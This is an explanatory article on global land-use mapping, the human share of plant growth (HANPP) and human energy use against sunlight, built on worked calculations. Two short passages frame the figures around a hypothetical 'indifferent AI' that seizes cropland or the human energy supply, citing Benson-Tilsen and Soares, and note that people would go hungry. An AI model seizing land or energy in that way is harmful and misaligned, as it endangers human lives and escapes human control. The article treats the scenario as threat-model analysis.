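Satellites record land cover, meaning whatever is on the ground, such as trees, grass or concrete. They are much worse at detecting land use, because a meadow with cattle on it looks much like a meadow without them. Government statistics record land use but give little detail about where in the country it happens. Mapmakers combine the two sources and need rules for places where they conflict.

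Matej and colleagues divide the world into cells of about one square kilometre at the equator. They take land cover from a European Space Agency series with a resolution of 300 metres, subtract water, and then assign the land in a fixed order, so that no piece of ground has two uses:

1. Built-up land is whatever the satellite series classes as urban, plus 5 percent of the cropland in each cell, to allow for villages and roads too small to show up.
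2. Cropland follows each country's FAO total, which they spread over the land that looks most suitable.
3. Unproductive wilderness is land where plants would add less than 20 grams of carbon per square metre a year even without people.
4. Other wilderness is land with no detectable human presence, according to an index of roads, settlement and farming, or forest that a separate survey classes as intact.
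5. Pasture follows each country's FAO total, spread over the suitable land that remains.
6. Forestry takes the remaining forest with more than 40 percent tree cover.
7. Everything left over becomes additional grazing land.

Suppose a country reports 100,000 km² of cropland and the satellite series shows 125,000 km² of highly suitable land. Matej and colleagues then count 80 percent of the suitable area in each cell as cropland and leave the rest available for pasture. If the series shows only 80,000 km², they count all of it as cropland and take the other 20,000 km² from less suitable land beside it, such as patchworks of fields and natural vegetation. If the country still doesn't have enough plausible land, they reduce the reported total.

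The finished map has 32 classes. Cropland has 24 of them: 22 crops or groups of crops (such as wheat, rice and coffee), fodder, and fallow land. Built-up land has one. Grazing land has two, one nearly treeless and one of open woodland, and forestry has two, coniferous and other. The three wilderness classes are unused land, land that people may occasionally visit for firewood or mushrooms, and unproductive land such as desert and snow.

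The rules affect the result more than the map's fine grid suggests. The allowance for villages and roads, 5 percent of the world's cropland, is about 0.8 million km², so roughly half of the built-up area comes from this allowance rather than from satellite detection. Grazing land comes last, so its area includes the errors from every earlier step. The land-cover series is a little over 70 percent accurate overall and about 90 percent accurate for cropland. FAO compared six detailed cropland maps, found that they disagreed, and now uses a combined map that records how many of the six show cropland at each point.

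### Change over time

Matej and colleagues fit their cropland to FAO's totals, so their global cropland trend is mostly FAO's and shouldn't count as independent evidence. FAO reports that cropland grew by 0.78 million km², or 5 percent, between 2001 and 2023, while pasture shrank by 1.51 million km², or 4 percent. From 1964 to 2023, total farmland expanded by 8 percent, while the population grew to about two and a half times its size.

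The yearly maps also show where each change happened and which crop or use was behind it. For example, Matej and colleagues report that between 1992 and 2020, oil crops spread in Central Kalimantan in Indonesian Borneo, forestry moved into wilderness in the Brazilian state of Amazonas, and farmers abandoned cropland in the Karlovy Vary region of Czechia. Their wilderness figures are weaker evidence of change, especially for the 1990s, because the surveys of intact forest date from 2000, 2013, 2016 and 2020. They interpolated between those years and assumed that nothing changed before 2000.

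A small net change can also hide large changes in individual places. A field abandoned in Czechia and a field of the same size cleared in Brazil cancel out in the world total. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *HILDA+ Global land use change*, another set of maps built from satellite data and statistics, puts the share of land that changed use between 1960 and 2019 at 32 percent, about four times earlier estimates. People also farm about a third of land, but that is a separate measure.

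### Worked example: land per person

A million km² is 10^12 square metres. Shared among 8 billion people, it comes to

10^12 / (8 × 10^9) = 125 m² each

Multiplying any area in millions of km² by 125 therefore gives square metres per person.

| | Million km² | Square metres per person |
|---|---|---|
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 200 |
| Cropland | 16 | 2,000 |
| Pasture (FAO) | 32 | 4,000 |
| Forestry (Matej and colleagues) | 19.9 | 2,500 |
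| All ice-free land | 130 | 16,250 |

Each person's share of cropland would be a square about 45 metres on a side, or roughly 2,000 square metres. FAO's unrounded figures give 0.19 hectares, or 1,900 square metres. Including pasture raises the share to 6,000 square metres, a little less than a football pitch. Cropland per person has fallen by about a fifth since 2001, when it was 0.24 hectares, even though total cropland has grown.

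### Worked example: the area of 8 billion bodies

A person standing in a packed crowd takes up about a quarter of a square metre. Everyone alive, standing that close together, would cover

8 × 10^9 × 0.25 m² = 2 × 10^9 m², or 2,000 km²

That is about the size of Mauritius. A person lying down fits in a rectangle two metres by half a metre, or one square metre, so everyone together would cover 8,000 km², slightly less than Crete.

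The farmland that feeds them covers 48 million km²:

48,000,000 / 8,000 = 6,000

Farmland therefore covers 6,000 times the area of all human bodies lying down, and 24,000 times their area standing up. Not all of it is necessary, since some grows cotton or fuel and many pastures produce very little. But cropland alone covers 2,000 times the area of the bodies lying down, and if farmers managed with a tenth of it, the ratio would still be 200. Fishing makes little difference, since the FAO estimates that 95 percent of food comes from land.

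Almost all the land people use is their habitat rather than the space their bodies occupy. An indifferent AI seeking open land would gain an area the size of Crete by removing every human body. It would gain 200 times as much by taking a tenth of the cropland, and people would go hungry even though the AI had not touched them.

The ratio can't show that an AI would choose farmland. Arneth and colleagues class 12 percent of ice-free land as barren or rocky, about 16 million km², as much as all the world's cropland. A machine that needed only space could start there, but by Benson-Tilsen and Soares' argument it would still have no reason to spare farmland it could easily use. The land that solar panels and data centres might need requires a separate calculation.

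### Fertility, water and intensity

All these figures count a square kilometre of river delta the same as a square kilometre of thin hillside soil. This makes the loss of food from urban growth look smaller than it was. According to FAO, cities grew by 0.38 million km² between 1992 and 2015, which is only 0.3 percent of ice-free land, but 0.24 million km² of the new urban land had been cropland, including some of the most fertile in the world.

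Water makes a similar difference. Farmers can irrigate only about 23 percent of cropland, but this land produces 48 percent of the world's crops by value. On average, an irrigated hectare produces crops worth 3.2 times as much as those from a hectare that depends on rain. This is partly because irrigated land yields 76 percent more per hectare. Irrigation also lets farmers grow a second or third crop in a year and choose more valuable crops, such as vegetables. Agriculture takes 72 percent of all the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Diverting this water could severely cut the food supply, even if no farmland were occupied.

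Intensity of use has changed far more than area. Between 1964 and 2023, the world's cereal harvest grew by 213 percent while the harvested area grew by about 10 percent. Harvested area counts a field twice if it bears two crops in a year, so it can rise while the land in use shrinks. FAO estimates that this is what happened to cereals:

1964: 667 million hectares harvested / 0.75 harvests a year ≈ 890 million hectares of land

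2023: 741 million hectares harvested / 0.95 harvests a year = 780 million hectares of land

The estimate assumes that farmers harvest cereals as often as other crops. If they do, the world now grows more than three times as much grain as it did six decades ago on 12 percent less land, helped by better seeds, more irrigation and over four times as much fertiliser per hectare. A map of cereal land would show only the slight decrease in area, so ecologists who want to know how heavily people use the land also measure how much of its plant growth people take.

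## How to measure the share of plant growth people take

Net primary production (NPP), the plant growth left over after the plants' own respiration, feeds nearly every animal, fungus and microbe on land. People use about two-thirds of the land but take a much smaller share of what grows there, because they take most of the growth in a wheat field, while a few cattle on dry scrub eat very little of it.

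The standard measure is the human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP). Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, define it as the growth that would happen without any land use, minus the growth that remains in the ecosystem after harvest:

HANPP = potential NPP − remaining NPP

People open this gap in two ways. They harvest plants, and they replace natural vegetation with fields, pastures and roads that often grow less. The same quantity is therefore

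HANPP = harvest + growth prevented by land use

Published tables usually label potential growth NPPpot, actual growth before harvest NPPact, remaining growth NPPeco, harvest HANPPharv and prevented growth HANPPluc (for "land-use change"). Harvest includes plant material that people kill but don't collect, such as the roots of a cereal crop. Many studies also include plant material burned in fires that people start.

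### Worked example: a hectare of wheat

Suppose a forest on one hectare would add 6.0 tonnes of carbon a year, and a farmer has replaced it with wheat that yields 4 tonnes of grain. The grain is about 12 percent water, which leaves 3.5 tonnes of dry matter, and 45 percent of that is carbon. The other figures below are round but realistic.

| | Tonnes of carbon a year |
|---|---|
| Grain | 1.6 |
| Straw and chaff | 2.4 |
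| Roots | 0.5 |
| **Harvest** | **4.5** |
| Weeds, and leaves that fall or feed insects before harvest | 0.6 |
| **Actual growth** | **5.1** |
| **Growth prevented** (6.0 − 5.1) | **0.9** |

Adding harvest to prevented growth gives 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4 tonnes. Subtracting the remaining growth from the potential gives 6.0 − 0.6 = 5.4 tonnes. The two answers should always agree, so comparing them is a useful way to check figures. HANPP on this hectare is 90 percent of potential growth.

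If the farmer adds fertiliser and the whole crop doubles, the harvest rises to 9.0 tonnes and actual growth to 9.6, more than the forest would produce. Prevented growth becomes negative, at 6.0 − 9.6 = −3.6 tonnes, and HANPP is 9.0 − 3.6 = 5.4 tonnes. The field now yields twice as much bread, but HANPP is the same as before because the weeds and insects still get 0.6 tonnes.

People leave more plant growth on the average hectare of the world's cropland than on this one. Dividing the 2020 totals from Matej and colleagues by their cropland area gives 5.5 tonnes of potential growth per hectare, 4.3 tonnes of harvest and −0.5 tonnes of prevented growth. HANPP is then 3.8 tonnes, or 68 percent of potential growth.

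### From one field to the world

Potential growth has to be estimated with a computer model, since most productive land has no untouched vegetation left to measure. Matej and colleagues ran LPJ-GUESS, a model that simulates how vegetation responds to climate, with historical weather and no farming or forestry. The model's cells are about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and the team used local temperature and rainfall to spread each result over cells of about one kilometre.

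For crops, they start from the tonnages that governments report to the FAO and add residues, roots and losses, much as in the wheat example. They make similar additions for wood, because the official figures cover logs without bark and leave out branches, leaves, roots and the undergrowth that felling destroys. They assume that a managed forest grows as fast as a wild one, so they count no growth as lost to forestry.

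Matej and colleagues estimate grazing indirectly because nobody weighs the grass that animals eat. They calculate how much feed each country's livestock need, then subtract the feed crops and crop residues the animals receive. This method magnifies percentage errors in the estimated demand. If a herd needs 10 million tonnes of feed and records account for 6 million, grazing must supply 4 million. If the herd needs 11 million, grazing must supply 5 million, so a 10 percent error in demand becomes a 25 percent error in grazing. In some countries, including India, the calculated demand was more than the pastures could grow, so the researchers raised the modelled growth of treeless pasture by up to three times to cover it.

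Losses to fire are even harder to measure. In *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) used earlier research for the losses from burning forests to clear land. They added their own estimate for shifting cultivation, in which farmers burn a patch, crop it for a few years and move on. The website Reducing Suffering, which went through the study's supplement, reports that they estimated the area burned partly from how many people live by this kind of farming and how much food each one needs. They left out grassland fires for lack of data. Haberl and colleagues add that people put out natural fires as well as starting new ones, so the net effect could be smaller than the total burned.

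### Results from 1986 to 2005

The ecologist Peter Vitousek and three colleagues made the subject well known in 1986 with a paper that gave three estimates, each based on a different definition. Haberl and colleagues list these estimates as amounts of carbon. The last column applies each definition to the unfertilised hectare of wheat.

| Definition | What it counts | World total (Gt C a year) | Share of potential | Wheat hectare (tonnes) |
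|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Plants that people and livestock consume, and timber | 2.6 | 3% | 1.6 |
| Middle | Also everything else that grows on cropland and tree plantations, logging waste, land clearing and fires | 20.3 | 27% | 5.1 |
| High | Also growth prevented by land use | 29.5 | 39% | 6.0 |

The high figure became famous as "40 percent". Some writers used it to argue that the human population and economy could not double more than once without running out of plants. Haberl and colleagues say this argument has lost credibility, because harvests can grow without an equal rise in HANPP, as on the fertilised field.

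In 2007 Haberl and a larger team applied the formula used here to the year 2000, using detailed maps of land use. They found that HANPP was 15.6 Gt C, or 23.8 percent of potential growth. According to *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014), harvest made up 53 percent of the total, growth prevented by land use 40 percent, and human-caused fires 7 percent. The fire share is the least certain, since Haberl and colleagues later put it at about 12 percent for the same year.

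Krausmann and colleagues then used the method to estimate HANPP back to 1910. It rose from 6.9 Gt C in 1910 to 14.8 Gt C in 2005, or from 13 to 25 percent of potential growth. HANPP grew more slowly than the population, which nearly quadrupled, and the world economy, which grew about seventeenfold. HANPP per person fell from 3.9 to 2.3 tonnes of carbon a year.

Higher crop yields explain most of the improvement. On the average hectare of cropland, land use prevented plant growth containing 2.35 tonnes of carbon in 1910, but only 1.17 tonnes in 2005. Although cropland nearly doubled in area, the total growth prevented on it was slightly lower in 2005 than in 1910. Coal and oil also helped by replacing firewood and draft animals. In Austria before 1950, 15 to 20 percent of farmland was used to feed draft animals.

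In some countries, HANPP has fallen. Haberl and colleagues describe a study of Austria, covering only growth above ground, in which HANPP fell from about 60 percent of potential growth in 1830 to about 50 percent in 1995, although the population doubled and the harvest rose by around 70 percent. Fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation made much of this possible, but HANPP doesn't measure the damage they do to soil, water and wildlife. A falling HANPP is therefore weak evidence that farming has become less harmful to the land.

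Krausmann and colleagues projected that HANPP would reach 27 to 29 percent by 2050 if efficiency kept improving at past rates. Adding 250 EJ a year of energy from crops and wood, the top of the range the IPCC had considered, would raise it to 44 percent.

### The latest totals

The newest global figures come from the land-use maps of Matej and colleagues, for 2020:

| | Potential growth (Gt C a year) | Harvest | Growth prevented | HANPP | Share of potential |
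|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 8.6 | 6.8 | −0.9 | 5.9 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 23.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 15% |
| Forestry | 14.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Built-up land | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 83% |
| All land, including wilderness | 62.3 | 10.3 | 1.4 | 11.7 | 19% |

The paper's table gives 20 percent for built-up land, which looks like a misprint. Under the paper's assumptions, people cut a sixth of potential growth there and prevent another two-thirds, for a total of five-sixths, or 83 percent.

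Cropland covers about an eighth of the land but accounts for half of HANPP, while grazing land covers three times that area and accounts for less than a third. The share of plant growth people take is highest in Europe, at 36 percent, followed by Asia at 30 percent. Crops in Asia grow so much more than natural vegetation would that land use increases the region's total plant growth. In Africa, where yields are low, cropland reduces plant growth by about 0.5 Gt C a year.

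A trend in the share people take should come from a single series calculated in the same way throughout, so the estimates of 25 percent for 2005 and 19 percent for 2020 don't show that people take less than they did. Most of the difference in tonnes comes from cropland, where Krausmann and colleagues found 1.6 Gt C of prevented growth and Matej and colleagues found a gain of 0.9 Gt C. Yields did rise in those 15 years, but the two teams also used different vegetation models. The newer accounts also use lower estimates of how much cattle eat and leave out vegetation fires.

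### How much land has passed a safe level

*Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) maps where the pressure falls, which a world average can't show. It uses another vegetation model and covers every year since 1600, in cells half a degree across. The aim was to measure how much land had lost its "functional integrity", meaning its capacity to keep carbon, water and nutrients moving as an intact ecosystem does.

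The researchers used two measures. One is HANPP as a share of the plant growth typical of the Holocene, the period of fairly stable climate since the last ice age. The other, EcoRisk, rates how far conditions in an ecosystem have shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1. To decide how much change is too much, the researchers compared both measures with independent indicators of the state of the biosphere. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Biointegrity data viewer*, land leaves the safe zone when HANPP passes 5 percent or EcoRisk passes 0.35, and enters the high-risk zone at 23 percent or 0.55.

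Stenzel and colleagues found that 60 percent of the land is beyond the local boundary and that 38 percent is already at high risk. These are shares of land area, not of the plant growth people take. A pasture that loses 6 percent of its growth counts towards the 60 percent just as a wheat field does. The result also depends heavily on where the thresholds are set, and the researchers say that finding a threshold for the whole planet still needs work.

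### Why the estimates differ

The choice of definition affects the estimate most. Vitousek applied three definitions to the same data and got estimates ranging from 3 to 39 percent. Haberl and colleagues report that a recalculation using all three definitions and much better data for 2000 confirmed the original results. A 2001 study by Stuart Rojstaczer and colleagues had put the uncertainty range for the middle definition alone at 10 to 55 percent, but it relied on global averages where detailed maps already existed.

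The vegetation model matters less than one might expect. For 2000, Matej and colleagues list models whose potential growth runs from 59.8 to 78.2 Gt C a year, a difference of 31 percent. Raising all the potential growth in their 2020 accounts by 31 percent gives a rough idea of the effect. The harvest stays the same, because it comes from statistics, but the growth that people appear to prevent rises by about 3.4 Gt C:

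(11.7 + 3.4) / (62.3 × 1.31) = 15.1 / 81.6 ≈ 19%

The share hardly changes, even though HANPP in tonnes rises by more than a quarter. A share calculated from one study's total HANPP and another study's potential plant growth lacks this stability.

The date of the baseline has a larger effect. Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes plants grow faster, at least in the models, so potential growth rises over time. Reducing Suffering quotes potentials of 52 Gt C for 1910 and 59 for 2005 from the supplement to Krausmann's study. Subtracting HANPP leaves 45 Gt C for the rest of nature in 1910 and 44 in 2005, so the remainder hardly changed while HANPP doubled. Measured against the 1910 potential, the reduction in 2005 is 8 Gt C out of 52, or 15 percent instead of 25.

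Both percentages are correct, but they use different baselines. The 25 percent figure comes from comparing today's land with the same land under today's air but without farming. The 15 percent figure comes closer to a comparison with a world that also had no industry. The second comparison is less certain because it relies on the modelled effect of carbon dioxide being accurate. One satellite-based series, which Haberl and colleagues cite, shows land NPP almost constant at 53.6 Gt C a year from 1982 to 2009, although an earlier satellite study found a 6 percent rise between 1982 and 1999.

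Most studies also leave out the sea, where about half of the world's NPP occurs. Dividing the 11.7 Gt C of HANPP on land by roughly 105 Gt C for land and sea together gives 11 percent. Fishing complicates the calculation, because people eat very little plankton but eat fish that ate smaller fish that ate plankton. *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* cites an estimate that the world's catch, including fish thrown back, needed 8 percent of aquatic production in 1988–1991. That figure counts all the plankton needed to feed the catch through the food chain, so it isn't comparable with a harvest on land.

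The share of plant growth a country takes depends on whether its imports count. A country that imports soybeans to feed its pigs uses plant growth from another country's land. The *Product level dataset on embodied Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production 1990-2020* (2025) traces such links between 222 countries for 161 crops, as well as for animal and wood products. Assigning HANPP to the countries that consume the products changes the national figures but not the world total.

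### The objection that nobody consumes much of it

Much of HANPP is either growth that people prevented or harvest that stays in the field, although the word "appropriation" suggests something that people have taken and used. Lant (2021), in *HANPP*, asks whether people have appropriated the roots and straw that stay in a grain field and feed decomposers.

Reducing Suffering estimates this from the 2007 study. Of the 8.18 Gt C that people harvested in 2000, 2.46 Gt C went straight back to the land as roots, unused residues, logging waste and dung. People carried off the remaining 5.7 Gt C, which is about 9 percent of potential growth instead of 23.8 percent. On the wheat hectare, HANPP drops from 5.4 to 3.7 tonnes if the roots and half the straw stay in the soil.

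Other critics would drop the concept altogether because it has so many competing definitions. Haberl and colleagues reply that the right definition depends on the question. Researchers studying how far people dominate an ecosystem should count the roots and straw, because people decided what grew there and when it died, but those studying the land's carbon balance might leave out whatever returns to the soil. Haberl and colleagues ask only that researchers state which definition they used.

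This is a good defence of the measure, but not of every description of it. Haberl told Scientific American that human activity leaves ecosystems with 23.8 percent less energy from photosynthesis than they would otherwise have. If worms and fungi eat the 2.46 Gt C that goes back to ecosystems, the reduction is closer to 20 percent.

The broad definition is better for questions about habitat. A farmer can't grow grain without stalks and roots, or while a forest stands on the field, so producing the 1.6 tonnes of carbon in the grain takes up the full 5.4 tonnes. The narrow definition is suited to measuring how much plant matter the human economy uses.

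### Plant growth as power

Plant matter is stored energy, so a yearly flow of carbon converts to watts. The step that needs care is the energy per gram of carbon. Lant uses 32,800 joules, which is what a gram of pure carbon releases when it burns. Plants also contain hydrogen, which burns too. Dry plant matter releases about 18,000 joules per gram and is roughly 46 percent carbon, which works out at about 39,000 joules per gram of carbon. One gigatonne of carbon a year is then

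10^15 g × 39,000 J/g / (3.156 × 10^7 s) ≈ 1.24 × 10^12 W, or 1.24 TW

With Lant's figure it is 1.04 TW.

| | Gt C a year | TW at 32,800 J/g | TW at 39,000 J/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential growth on land, 2020 | 62.3 | 65 | 77 |
| Actual growth on land, from satellite data | 53.6 | 56 | 66 |
| HANPP in 2000 | 15.6 | 16 | 19 |
| HANPP in 2005 | 14.8 | 15 | 18 |
| HANPP in 2020 | 11.7 | 12 | 14 |

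Plant growth on land therefore amounts to roughly 60 to 80 TW. The human share is 15 to 20 TW by the older totals and 12 to 14 TW by the newest. For comparison, people use 19 TW as fuel and electricity. Some of the human share is not available for use, because HANPP includes growth that land use prevented. The harvest alone was about 13 TW in 2020.

Human bodies run on far less. Averaged over children and adults, a person burns about 2,100 kilocalories a day:

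2,100 × 4,184 J / 86,400 s ≈ 102 W

102 W × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 0.8 TW

Krausmann's study used a figure of 4 gigajoules of food a year for each person in shifting cultivation, which is 127 watts. At that rate, the total power of all human bodies would be 1.0 TW instead of 0.8 TW. HANPP is about 15 to 24 times the 0.8 TW figure.

Most of the difference goes to animals, waste and growth that never happened. Haberl and colleagues report that in 2000 about 60 percent of HANPP was harvest, in the sense that includes fires, and that people used two-thirds of this. Of the part they used, about 60 percent fed livestock and only 14 percent was plant food for people:

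15.6 × 0.60 × 2/3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.9 Gt C, or 1.1 TW

The 6.1 billion people alive then burned about 0.6 TW of energy from food. Spoilage, processing and leftovers account for much of the rest, and people also ate meat and milk.

If the plant matter people grow to eat has grown in proportion to the population since then, it now comes to about 1.4 TW. A machine that burned plants for fuel could match the combined power of all human bodies by taking 6 percent of the harvest. Few people would notice at first if it took straw, but taking the same energy from food crops would use up more than half of them.

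## How to compare human power use with sunlight

Total energy supply is all the fuel and electricity that enters the human economy in a year, before conversion losses. The most widely quoted count comes from the Energy Institute, a British professional body for people who work in energy. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* gives 600.31 EJ for 2025, the first year above 600. Dividing by 31.6 converts it to power:

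600.31 / 31.6 ≈ 19.0 TW

Many articles still put human power use at 18 TW, which was right for 2022, when energy supply was 569 EJ. Supply has grown by an average of 1.4 percent a year since 2015, which adds a terawatt about every four years. 2026 may not follow that trend, because war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil and gas tankers in late February.

Shared among 8 billion people, 19 TW is about 2,400 watts each, or some 24 times the power of a human body.

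### Why sources give anything from 18 to 21 TW

Some of the spread comes from different ways of counting electricity. Statisticians can record the energy in the coal that a power plant burns, but a wind farm has no fuel to record. For wind farms, solar panels and dams, the Energy Institute therefore counts only the electricity they produce. For nuclear power it counts the reactor's heat, which it estimates by assuming that a third of the heat becomes electricity. A nuclear plant that generates 1 EJ of electricity adds 3 EJ to the total, while a wind farm with the same output adds 1 EJ.

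Until 2024, the Institute used a substitution method, which counted the fossil fuel that would have generated the same electricity. If a fossil-fuel plant turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, 1 EJ from either a wind farm or a reactor counts as 2.5 EJ. In 2025, dams, wind and solar panels produced about 36 EJ of electricity and reactors about 10 EJ. The old method would have changed the total by roughly

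36 × (2.5 − 1) − 10 × (3 − 2.5) ≈ +49 EJ

That makes about 650 EJ, or 20.6 TW. Some scientific reports, including several from the IPCC, count nuclear power as electricity too. This takes about 21 EJ off the published total and leaves 18.4 TW.

Counting firewood makes a similar difference. The Energy Institute counts commercially traded fuels and modern renewables. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, also includes wood, dung and other plant matter that people burn for heat. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* gives 655 EJ for 2025, or 20.8 TW.

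| 2025, in EJ | Energy Institute | IEA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 201 | 194 | −7 |
| Natural gas | 151 | 149 | −2 |
| Coal | 166 | 179 | +13 |
| Nuclear | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Renewables, including dams | 52 | 101 | +49 |
| **Total** | **600** | **655** | **+55** |

(The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Fossil fuels make up 86 percent of the Energy Institute's total but only 80 percent of the IEA's. The Energy Institute leaves out wood and charcoal used for cooking, which matters most in poor countries. Most households in eastern Africa cook with these fuels, so the Energy Institute's figure for the region works out at 142 watts per person, barely more than a human body's own power.

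Firewood is also part of the harvest in HANPP, so anyone who adds the IEA's total to the plant harvest counts it twice.

Even one agency's figures can change between publications. The IEA's *Context and scenario design*, a chapter of its yearly outlook, puts supply in 2024 at 654 EJ, while the newer review puts it at 646 EJ.

The heat content of a fuel can also be defined in two ways, with or without the heat released when the water vapour from burning it condenses. The Energy Institute leaves that heat out. Including it adds about 5 percent to the figures for coal and oil and 10 percent to the figure for gas, which would raise the Institute's total to about 634 EJ, or 20.1 TW.

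A much lower figure usually measures useful energy instead of supply. Van der Leun (2026), in *Useful energy demand (IEA)*, explains that the IEA introduced this measure in its 2026 outlook and that it covers only the energy that directly provides a service such as movement, heat or cooling. Ordinary energy statistics don't record useful energy, so estimates depend on assumptions about the efficiency of engines, boilers and appliances. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, report that about two-thirds of all primary energy is lost before it does anything useful. In transport, 105 units of energy go in and only 20 move people or goods. If a third of the total is useful, about 6 TW of the 19 TW supplied provides a service.

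| Way of counting energy in 2025 | EJ | TW |
|---|---|---|
| Useful energy | about 200 | 6 |
| Energy Institute, with nuclear power as electricity | 580 | 18.4 |
| Energy Institute, as published | 600 | 19.0 |
| Energy Institute, with the heat of condensing vapour | 634 | 20.1 |
| Energy Institute, old substitution method | 650 | 20.6 |
| IEA, with firewood | 655 | 20.8 |

Supply is the better measure to compare with sunlight, because both are amounts of energy before conversion. Any of the supply figures will do, since the highest is only 13 percent above the lowest. The calculations below use 19 TW.

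### How much sunlight arrives

At Earth's average distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the Sun above the atmosphere receives 1,361 watts, a value called the solar constant. NASA's SORCE satellite, launched in 2003, established the modern value, and a similar instrument on the International Space Station has continued the measurements since 2018.

Both instruments let sunlight through an opening of known size into a black cavity, which an electric heater keeps at a steady temperature. When a shutter opens and sunlight comes in, the heater needs less power to maintain that temperature, and the drop in its power equals the power of the sunlight. Earlier instruments gave about 1,365 watts because stray light got into the cavity, so older textbooks have slightly higher figures.

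The solar constant varies by about 0.1 percent over the Sun's 11-year cycle. Earth's changing distance from the Sun has a larger effect, making sunlight about 3.4 percent stronger than average in early January and about 3.3 percent weaker in early July.

Earth blocks as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius would, so the area to use is that of the disc:

π × (6.371 × 10^6 m)² ≈ 1.275 × 10^14 m²

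1.275 × 10^14 × 1,361 ≈ 1.735 × 10^17 W, or about 173,500 TW

Most sources round this to 173,000 or 174,000 TW. Incoming sunlight averages 1,361 / 4 ≈ 340 watts per square metre over Earth's whole surface, day and night, because a sphere has four times the area of a disc with the same radius. Half the planet is in darkness at any moment, and most of the other half receives light at a slant. Multiplying 1,361 by the area of the whole surface, a common mistake, therefore gives a total four times too high.

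### From the top of the atmosphere to the ground

Clouds, air and the ground reflect about 100 of those 340 watts back into space. The measurement comes from CERES, a set of instruments that NASA has flown on several satellites since 2000 to scan the Earth and record the sunlight it reflects.

Water vapour, ozone, clouds and dust absorb about 80 watts more. Satellites detect only the light that leaves the top of the atmosphere, so they can't directly measure this absorption or the light that reaches the ground. Researchers use satellite images from instruments such as MODIS to map clouds and dust, calculate how much light gets through, and check the results against readings from light meters on the ground. Their figures for the surface are therefore less certain than those for the top of the atmosphere, by perhaps 5 watts per square metre.

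About 185 watts per square metre reach the surface, which absorbs 160 and reflects 25. Most of the reflected 25 watts escapes to space and is already part of the 100 that CERES records, so it shouldn't be subtracted again:

340 − 100 − 80 = 160

Land receives about 184 watts per square metre, nearly the same as the global average. Over 149 million km² that makes

1.49 × 10^14 × 184 ≈ 2.74 × 10^16 W, or 27,400 TW

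Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a round figure of 10^7 joules of sunlight per square metre a day, or 116 watts per square metre. The measured average is 1.6 × 10^7 joules, so the energy in living matter equals about six days of sunlight instead of the ten that their figure implies.

### The ratio at each level

| Sunlight | TW | Human use as a share | Time to deliver a year's human use |
|---|---|---|---|
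| Arriving at the top of the atmosphere | 173,500 | 1 part in 9,100 | 58 minutes |
| Absorbed by air and surface together | 122,000 | 1 part in 6,400 | 1.4 hours |
| Reaching the surface | 94,400 | 1 part in 5,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Reaching land | 27,400 | 1 part in 1,400 | 6 hours |
| Reaching cropland | 2,900 | 1 part in 150 | 2.4 days |

The popular statement that an hour of sunlight could power the world for a year comes from the top row. It holds for all the supply totals, since sunlight would take 63 minutes to deliver the IEA's 655 EJ. But nearly half of that sunlight never reaches the ground, and most of the rest falls on the sea. Six hours is the fairer figure for anyone planning to build solar power on land.

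An indifferent AI that took over the whole human energy supply would gain 19 TW, while sunlight delivers 1,400 times as much power to the land (see the land row). Data centres used 788 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Evans and Nam, which is an average of about 0.09 TW.

Human power use is about 0.011 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and human bodies hold about 0.012 percent of the carbon in living things. The similarity is a coincidence, since the first figure compares rates of energy flow, the second compares amounts of carbon, and the two need not change together. The Energy Institute reports that energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, so in about 1950 people used roughly 3 TW, or 0.002 percent of incoming sunlight. The bodies of the about 2.5 billion people alive then would have held about 0.004 percent of today's living carbon.

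The match also disappears if human power use is compared with the sunlight that reaches the surface, because it is 0.02 percent of that sunlight. This figure happens to equal humans' share of wet biomass, but that match is no more meaningful than the first.

### Heat from the interior, wind and tides

Earth's interior supplies about 47 TW. Geologists estimate the flow on land by measuring how fast the temperature rises down a borehole and how well the rock conducts heat. If it rises by 25°C per kilometre, and each metre of rock carries 2.6 watts per square metre for every degree of difference across it, the flow is

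0.025 × 2.6 = 0.065 watts per square metre

The seabed loses more heat than this, because much of it is younger and hotter. The average over the whole planet is about 0.09 watts per square metre, roughly a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the surface.

Tides dissipate about 3.7 TW, mostly by friction in shallow seas. This energy comes from Earth's spin, which the tides gradually slow. A small additional amount of the spin's energy goes into the Moon's orbit, so the Moon drifts away from Earth by 3.8 centimetres a year. Astronomers measure this drift by bouncing lasers off mirrors that astronauts left on the Moon, and the measurement provides a check on the 3.7 TW figure.

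Winds get their energy from sunlight, which heats the tropics more than the poles and so sets air moving between them. Sunlight supplies this energy at roughly 1,000 TW, and friction removes it at the same rate. Turbines could capture only part of it, because much of it is high in the atmosphere and each turbine slows the air for the ones behind it.

| Flow | TW | Compared with human energy use |
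|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching land | 27,400 | 1,400 times |
| Wind | about 1,000 | about 50 times |
| Plant growth on land | 60–80 | 3 to 4 times |
| Heat from Earth's interior | 47 | 2.5 times |
| **Human energy use** | **19** | |
| Tides | 3.7 | one-fifth |
| Human bodies | 0.8 | one twenty-fourth |

People already use energy five times as fast as the tides lose it, and 40 percent as fast as heat leaves the planet's interior. An industry a hundred times the size of today's would need 1,900 TW. Of these flows, only sunlight could supply that much, and the alternative would be a stock of stored energy, such as nuclear fuel.

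### Worked example: solar panels for 19 TW

The area of panels equals the power required, divided by the average sunlight and the efficiency of the panels. At 20 percent efficiency, and with the land's average of 184 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel gives about 37 watts:

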